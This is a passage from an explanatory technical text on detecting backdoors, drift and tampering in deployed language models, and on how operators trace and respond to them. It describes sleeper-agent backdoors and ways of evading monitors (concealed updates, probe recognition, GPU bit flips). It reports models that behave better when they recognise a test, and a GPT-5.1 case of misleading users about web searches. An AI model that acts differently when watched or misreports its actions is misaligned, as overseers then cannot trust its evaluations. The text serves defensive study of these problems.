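Researchers have since found methods to detect such backdoors from a model's weights or its internal activity. Some methods are meant to find the trigger before deployment, and others to recognise a triggered request when it arrives.

Microsoft's scanner is of the first kind. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on three common signs of a backdoor:

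1. The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random, as in STRIP.
2. When prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model tends to repeat fragments of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
3. Incomplete versions of the trigger also work.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they fit the three signs. It only has to run the model, without further training.

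*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) in models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. The sample of clean models was also small. Even a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models.

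Detecting a triggered request as it arrives avoids the problem of guessing the trigger. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (these are unrelated to the test prompts called probes elsewhere). As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the method takes the activations h at the last token of the prompt and computes

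score = h · u = Σ h_i u_i

where u is a direction that separates two contrasting groups of activations. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8), activations of (2, 1) score 2.0 and activations of (−1, 0.5) score −0.2. The researchers could find a useful direction from general contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The AUC was above 0.99, so a random triggered request almost always scored higher than a random ordinary one.

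As with STRIP, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections when triggers are rare. The operator could set a stricter threshold or run a slower check on the flagged requests.

The sleeper agents were also artificial. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that neither the scanner nor the linear probes can certify that a model has no backdoor. Deliberately planted backdoors may leave clearer traces than ones designed to avoid this kind of inspection.

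*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features didn't always control the switch in language. An operator who found and disabled one of them might therefore leave the backdoor working.

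Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its activations, so they have to look for odd answers in live traffic. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the meaning of each answer differs from a safe baseline and also tests the model with questions whose answers are known. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on one backdoored model. Output checks like this can detect a backdoor only after it has been triggered, and they may miss subtle damage, such as a small security hole in otherwise normal code.

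An operator that runs its own model should therefore compare the hash of its weights with that of a trusted copy, scan the model before deployment, and monitor its activations on every live request. A customer can do little about a well-hidden trigger except ask the provider to run these checks.

### Slow changes

A rare trigger hides a large change in behaviour by confining it to a few requests. A slow change can affect every request and still go unnoticed if the operator keeps updating the baseline. For example, if a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the rate falls by one percentage point a week, an alarm set at a five-point difference won't go off if the operator updates the baseline every week.

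| Week | Refusal rate | Difference from last week | Difference from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5 | 90% | 1 point | 5 points (alarm) |
| 10 | 85% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 30 | 65% | 1 point | 30 points |

A baseline updated weekly never triggers the alarm, while a fixed one triggers it in week five. With 1,000 test requests a week, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about one percentage point. The operator could so lower the threshold for the fixed baseline to three points without many false alarms, and would probably catch the fall around the third week. Lowering the threshold for the weekly baseline to one point would mostly produce false alarms.

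Several methods in earlier sections move the baseline after a change, so they can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Stability Monitor adopts the latest fingerprint after each alarm, and B3IT needs new border inputs after each change. CUSUM has the same weakness if the operator keeps revising the normal rate. Moving the baseline is reasonable after an authorised update, because otherwise the alarm would never stop. But four updates that each shift refusals by three points in the same direction add up to a 12-point shift, even if someone judged each one acceptable.

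Operators do better with two baselines, a recent one for detecting abrupt changes and a fixed one for detecting slow changes. They should move the fixed baseline only after someone has compared the model's current behaviour with the original and judged the whole difference acceptable.

Attackers can gradually manipulate a model that keeps learning from new data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), using a detector that looked for attacks on a computer network and relearned each week what normal traffic looked like. In what they called a "boiling frog" attack, an attacker could send slightly more useless traffic each week until the detector accepted a level it would once have flagged. For example, if a detector flags traffic more than 20% above last week's level, an attacker who raises traffic by 10% a week can reach 2.6 times the original level after ten weeks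 without triggering an alarm.

Rubinstein and colleagues reduced the problem by training the detector with robust statistics, which give extreme values less influence. Language models can have a similar weakness if their providers train them on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Kaneko mentions a 2024 attack that planted a backdoor by poisoning the preference data used in this kind of training.

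The operator of a model that keeps learning should compare each new version with both the first version and the previous one, using test inputs that stay out of the training data and that users can't influence. If the comparison with the first version raises an alarm, the operator needs old copies of the model and its training data to find out when the change began.

### Providers that recognise probes

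A fixed baseline cannot reveal a change if the provider tunes the new model to keep giving the expected answers to the operator's tests. Ristea and Mavroudis call this a concealed update. The provider must know or guess the tests, which is easy if they come from a public benchmark or if the operator has sent them many times before.

A provider can escape detection by recognising only some of the probes. As the previous section showed, a provider that substitutes 10% of its answers is far harder to detect than one that substitutes them all. A provider that replaces the model for all customers, but recognises 90% of the probes and answers those with the original model, is just as hard to detect, because only 10% of the probes receive substituted answers.

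The natural defence is to use probes that resemble ordinary traffic, because the provider can't treat them differently without doing the same to many real customers. The rank test from Zhu and colleagues does this. It also never repeats a prompt, so a provider can't detect it through the caches that speed up repeated requests.

Ordinary-looking probes are usually less sensitive than probes designed to detect small changes, and their sensitivity depends on the subject. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, the average power of the rank test against a 4-bit copy of Gemma was 0.39 with everyday conversations, 0.30 with maths problems and 0.14 with coding tasks. The researchers haven't tested the method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for any prompt that the substitute is likely to answer unusually.

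A provider might recognise the tests by their timing as well as their prompts, for example if one account sends a request at exactly the same minute every hour. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the tests blend in with other traffic.

They also suggest dividing the probes into a public set, which lets other people repeat the check, and a private set that the operator changes regularly. Suppose the operator randomly assigns 400 similar probes to two equal sets. Later, 30 answers in the private set have changed and none in the public set. If the provider treated both sets alike, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a billion. This would be strong evidence that the provider handles the public probes differently.

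The provider receives every probe, so it could recognise one that is sent again. But comparing answers over time usually requires sending the same prompt twice. An operator with a reference copy of the model can instead use each prompt once and compare the endpoint with the copy, as the rank test does. An operator without a copy can draw fresh prompts from a large pool each time and compare average behaviour. This gives the provider less to recognise, but requires more prompts because some samples will be harder than others.

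The best test may use real requests, because a provider that wants to save money or influence users has to alter the answers they receive. An operator with a reference copy could take a random sample of logged requests and apply the rank test to the answers its customers received. The provider would then have no separate probes to recognise. The operator would need to store the text and reproduce the original settings.

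No behavioural test can prove a model's identity to someone who suspects that the provider is determined to deceive them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation, in which special hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and software that produced it. Any change to the weights or software would alter the record. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and considerable engineering, and it fails if the provider controls the whole signing system.

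### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if nobody has told it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. The count probably understates the problem, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the rate at which a model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to misbehave covertly. A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer than it is.

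Later that month Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditing system. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The 13% and the 20.6% aren't comparable because they come from different tests, and a more artificial-looking scenario will produce a higher figure.

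A rise in evaluation awareness can make a model look safer to an operator who compares test results over time, even if its behaviour in production hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 1% = 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 4.2%, and if it recognises 80%, to 1.8%. As long as the model never mistakes a real request for a test, it still misbehaves 5% of the time in production.

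If the operator sends the same artificial prompts to staging and production, comparing the answers doesn't show whether the model treats real requests differently. The model may recognise the prompts as artificial in both places and give matching answers, which would lead the operator to conclude that the environments are consistent.

OpenAI has tried to reduce this difference by building tests from production traffic. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, had a new model write the next answer, and looked for bad behaviour in those answers. Because the prompts came from real users, they contained fewer signs of a test.

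Before GPT-5.1 was released, this method revealed that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information. Few people would have thought to write a test for that. The method can't easily cover situations that haven't come up in past traffic. Agents are also harder to test this way because the operator has to simulate their tools, and the model may still recognise the test if a simulated bank account or email server looks fake.

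An operator can replay real requests from its logs through the current model and compare the behaviour scores with those from its artificial tests. If the model misbehaves much more often on the real requests, even after the operator matches the two sets by topic and difficulty, the artificial tests are probably too easy for the model to recognise. The operator should then base its safety estimates on the replayed requests and a sample of live answers.

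## How is manipulation told apart from an ordinary fault?

Most behavioural alarms have innocent causes. Suppose that of 100 alarms at a service, 95 come from routine changes, four from faults and one from manipulation. If the operator can trace 90 of the routine alarms to entries in its change record (a list of releases, settings changes and hardware moves), ten alarms remain. Checking the record has raised the chance that a remaining alarm is manipulation from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, before anyone has examined the model.

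Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds of manipulation by how many times more often it accompanies manipulation than other causes. The odds are now 1 to 9. Suppose half of all manipulations involve an unrecorded edit to the system prompt, but only one in 20 of the other unexplained alarms do. Finding such an edit multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so they become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. That justifies a serious investigation, although a colleague may have forgotten to record the edit.

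This arithmetic assumes that a real attack is never mistaken for the effect of a recorded change. But an insider could hide an alteration in a scheduled release, and the alarm would then look routine. The operator should therefore check whether the recorded change could have caused the effect, as well as whether the times match. For example, an update to the document store can't cause the model to start refusing questions for which it retrieves no documents.

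### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that use few resources and don't alter the system. If the model is doing serious harm, the operator should take it out of service before investigating.

1. Confirm the shift with fresh samples. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, two independent false alarms in a row have a probability of only 0.25%.
2. Match the shift to recorded changes, including the provider's announcements and driver updates.
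3. Compare the hashes of the weights, the assembled system prompt, the filters and the serving software with those of the last approved release.
4. Use the log to find which servers, regions and routes give the new answers, and when each one started.
5. Replay old requests on production and on a reference copy. If only production gives new answers, something in production has changed. If both give the old answers, the users' requests have probably changed instead.
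6. In an isolated copy of the system, restore one component at a time to its approved version until the old behaviour returns.

Restoring one component at a time can mislead when there are two causes. If an altered prompt and a broken filter would each produce bad answers alone, restoring only one of them won't stop the bad answers. The operator should then start from the approved system and add one suspect component at a time, since either would reproduce the problem. This second test misses problems that need both components together, which restoring either one would fix. It is therefore worth running both tests before ruling out any component.

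A customer of a hosted model can confirm that its behaviour has changed, read the provider's announcements and, if the weights are public, compare the endpoint with a reference copy. The other checks need the provider's help, so customers can often detect a change without being able to tell whether it was deliberate.

### What different patterns suggest

| Evidence | Cause it supports | What else could explain it |
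|---|---|---|
| The shift reaches each server as a recorded release does | Authorised update | Someone hid an alteration in the release |
| One server's weights have the wrong hash, and its answers are worse on every subject | Damaged file | Crude sabotage |
| The weights have the wrong hash, and answers changed on only one subject | Manipulation | Somebody deployed an experimental version by mistake |
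| The prompt's hash changed without a recorded edit | Unauthorised edit | Missing paperwork, or a software bug |
| Only answers that use a certain web page changed | Poisoned page | The page's owner made an honest correction |
| All hashes match, but one machine gives bad answers | Hardware fault | An attack on the machine's memory |
| Old requests still get the old answers | Input shift | The replay missed a trigger |

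A behaviour change that serves somebody's purpose is more likely to be manipulation than a fault, because faults usually do indiscriminate damage. The line in Grok's prompt that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, for example, is very unlikely to have come from a hardware failure. But an attacker may only want to make a service unreliable, so indiscriminate damage doesn't rule out an attack.

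If the weights have the wrong hash, the operator can compare the file with the trusted copy, number by number. A failed disk or an interrupted download tends to corrupt one block of the file or cut off its end. Millions of tiny differences suggest that somebody trained the model further.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warns that a matching hash shows only that a file is the same as the source's copy, so it can't rule out tampering that happened before the source made the hash.

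### What query logs add

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still search for inputs that fool it. For example, they can send an image classifier thousands of slightly different versions of one image and keep the changes that bring it closer to a mistake. The NSA and its partners advise operators to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which can be a sign of such attempts.

A stateful detector stores earlier queries to recognise these runs. One example is Blacklight, which researchers at the University of Chicago introduced in 2022. It rounds an image's pixel values, hashes many short overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps some of the hashes as a fingerprint. A small edit affects only a few stretches, so near-identical images share most of their fingerprint, while unrelated images share almost none. Blacklight rejects any image whose fingerprint overlaps too much with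 an earlier one. In the researchers' tests, it detected all eight kinds of attack they tried, often after a handful of queries.

Stateful detectors look for runs of near-identical queries. In 2023 Feng, Hooda and colleagues took existing attacks that weren't designed to evade these detectors and adapted them to learn how different queries had to be to avoid rejection, then vary them by that much. The attacks' success rate against the detectors rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. So although a run of near-identical queries is good evidence of an attack, not finding one is only weak evidence of safety. Operators also need to rule out broken software that keeps retrying a request, which would usually send exact copies rather than slight variations.

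Logs of user feedback matter if the provider trains on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Suppose accounts less than a week old normally give 5% of all ratings. If they give 40 of the 100 thumbs-up for answers that recommend one brand of vitamins, that is 35 more than expected, and the standard deviation is about two. A popular video might have brought in many new users at once, so the operator should check whether the same accounts also rate answers on other subjects in ordinary ways.

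### Flipped bits in memory

A hash of the weights file can match while the model runs on different weights, because the chip works from a copy in its own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) altered that copy on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics chip that some cloud companies also rent out.

The researchers used Rowhammer, an attack that exploits how memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. Reading one row of memory over and over makes charge leak from the rows next to it, until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the same graphics chip, not access to the victim's files. The researchers found eight bits they could flip.

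Changing one bit can be enough because some bits affect a weight far more than others. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and ten for its finer digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing the last of the ten bits for finer digits alters the weight by at most 0.1%.

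The researchers tried this on five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts for each combination of classifier and bit, moving the victim's data each time to hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. One of the bits that landed in the top exponent position cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among its 1,000 categories. All five classifiers fell to 0.12% or less. Two other bits landed among the finer digits and had almost no effect.

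Any probe would detect such a collapse, and hashing the weights again in the chip's memory would show that they had changed. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaded the second check. They gained access to all of the chip's memory by flipping bits in the tables that control which program can use which part of it. They then changed one instruction in Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, although the weights were unchanged.

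Both attacks required the chip's error correction to be off. *GPUBreach* found it off by default at two cloud companies. Error correction stores extra bits that let the chip repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory, or detect two. On the A6000 it used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Error correction no longer gives full protection against bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia workstation chip, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. With error correction on, their A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour. They also found a triple flip that the chip "repaired" wrongly without reporting an error, and used it to take control of the host computer. The attack failed on the newer chips they tried and on chips with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in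 Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips. The attack therefore matters most to operators who share workstation chips with strangers.

An attack like this can leave traces. In a security notice, the research computing consortium OSG (2026) passes on Nvidia's advice to monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the chip replaces a bad row of memory with a spare. Failing memory produces the same signs, so an increase in them is a reason to check who else was using the chip and whether the errors stop when they leave.

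The lack of such signs is less informative. *GPUThor* notes that silent errors don't trigger remapping, and that the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Operators should therefore also follow the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to test live models periodically against expected or historical results.

### Attestation

Some methods provide evidence of what a server ran, so the operator doesn't have to infer it from the answers. One is attestation, which Ristea and Mavroudis suggest. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip makes a signed record of the weights and settings at start-up. Anyone can check the signatures without seeing the weights.

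If the behaviour changes while the record stays the same, the cause must be something not in the record, such as a retrieved document or a bit that flipped after the model loaded. Nvidia's confidential computing gives a single customer the whole graphics chip, which prevents another customer on the same chip from flipping bits, as in the 2025 attack.

Attestation also requires a key management system, and Ristea and Mavroudis say none yet exists for AI services at commercial scale. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever set up the protected area.

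### TOPLOC

TOPLOC, from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, doesn't need special chips. It uses the model's activations and works as follows:

1. After every 32 tokens, the server finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and notes their positions. Rounding errors affect large values least.
2. It compresses the positions and values into 258 bytes and sends them with the answer.
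3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through a reference copy in one pass and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. The checker compares the two sets and rejects the answer if too many values differ in size.

The compression stores a curve that passes through the positions and values of the largest activations. For example, if position 3 has the value 7 and position 5 has the value 11, both points lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the server can send just the 2 and the 1. If a checker's largest activations are also at positions 3 and 5, the formula gives 7 and 11. A different model's largest activations might be at positions 4 and 9, where the formula gives 9 and 19. Those numbers would almost certainly not match that model's values.

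The checker accepts up to 38 mismatches out of 128. In the tests, honest servers with different chips and software never had more than 28. A hidden prompt telling the model to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no errors. They chose the limits after seeing the honest results, which makes that record less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

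The overhead is low. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the server takes an extra 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check runs in 81 milliseconds. A service that gives a million 500-token answers a day would produce about 4 gigabytes of these records.

The checker can also test a random sample of batches. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model using computers its organisers didn't control, used TOPLOC to do this. The checks were up to 100 times faster than generation. If a checker tests 5% of batches, a server that fakes 100 of them has a 0.6% chance of going undetected.

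TOPLOC doesn't establish that the named model wrote the answer. A dishonest provider could write the text with a cheap model, run it through the named model to get the right activations, and pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such records proof that someone could reconstruct the activations, not proof of how the text was generated. TOPLOC may also miss small prompt edits, slight fine-tuning and 8-bit compression. Whoever runs the check needs the model's weights, and the customer must trust that person.

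### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and can then prove that those weights produced a particular result. If the proof also covers the choice of each token, the provider can't have used a cheaper model to write the answer. The customer still has to trust that the committed weights were good ones, but doesn't need to trust the provider's hardware or staff.

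This is too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

They report that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, but Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof. The first description seems more likely to be correct, because designers of these systems usually aim to make checking much faster than proving.

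| Method | What it establishes | Main cost | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The system that signed the answer started with the approved weights and software | Special chips, engineering and key management | The chip's maker and whoever set up the system |
| TOPLOC | The activations match the named model and prompt | 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token, plus 81 ms per check | Whoever runs the check |
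| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the result | About 44 minutes per token for a small model | Whoever supplied the weights |

The three methods are most useful for narrowing the search. If a TOPLOC check fails on one server and passes on the others, the operator knows to investigate that server. None of the methods can show that the approved weights are free of backdoors.

### Responding to a change

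The operator should save evidence before making repairs, because many repairs destroy it. Restarting a server erases its memory, which may be the only place a flipped bit exists. The operator should stop sending users to the affected server and disconnect it from the network, but leave it running. The operator should then copy the memory, error counts, logs, weights and assembled prompt, and record a hash of each copy. For some high-risk systems, legal reporting duties also restrict changes until the authorities have been told.

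The NSA and its partners recommend being able to return quickly to the "last known good state". That state must predate the manipulation, which may have happened long before the alarm. If an intruder altered the model on the 5th and the alarm sounded on the 20th, a backup from the 12th contains the alteration. The operator can replay the same requests on successive backups to find the first altered one. The operator should also block the intruder's access, for example by replacing stolen passwords. Otherwise, the intruder can repeat the attack on the restored model.

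The operator can roll back before it knows the cause, and it shouldn't wait to find the cause before warning people who may have acted on bad answers, such as programmers who received insecure code. The log shows who used the affected servers and when. If the evidence points to an attack on shared hardware, the operator should also tell the cloud company and its other customers.

The operator should change the baseline only after finding the cause of the new behaviour and approving it. If a monitor automatically adopts an altered model's answers as its baseline, the alarms stop, and restoring the genuine model sets them off again. While the cause is unknown, the operator can use a temporary baseline to detect further changes, but should keep the old baseline and leave the case open. After a rollback, the operator should compare fresh answers with the old baseline. If they still differ, the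 rollback did not undo every change.
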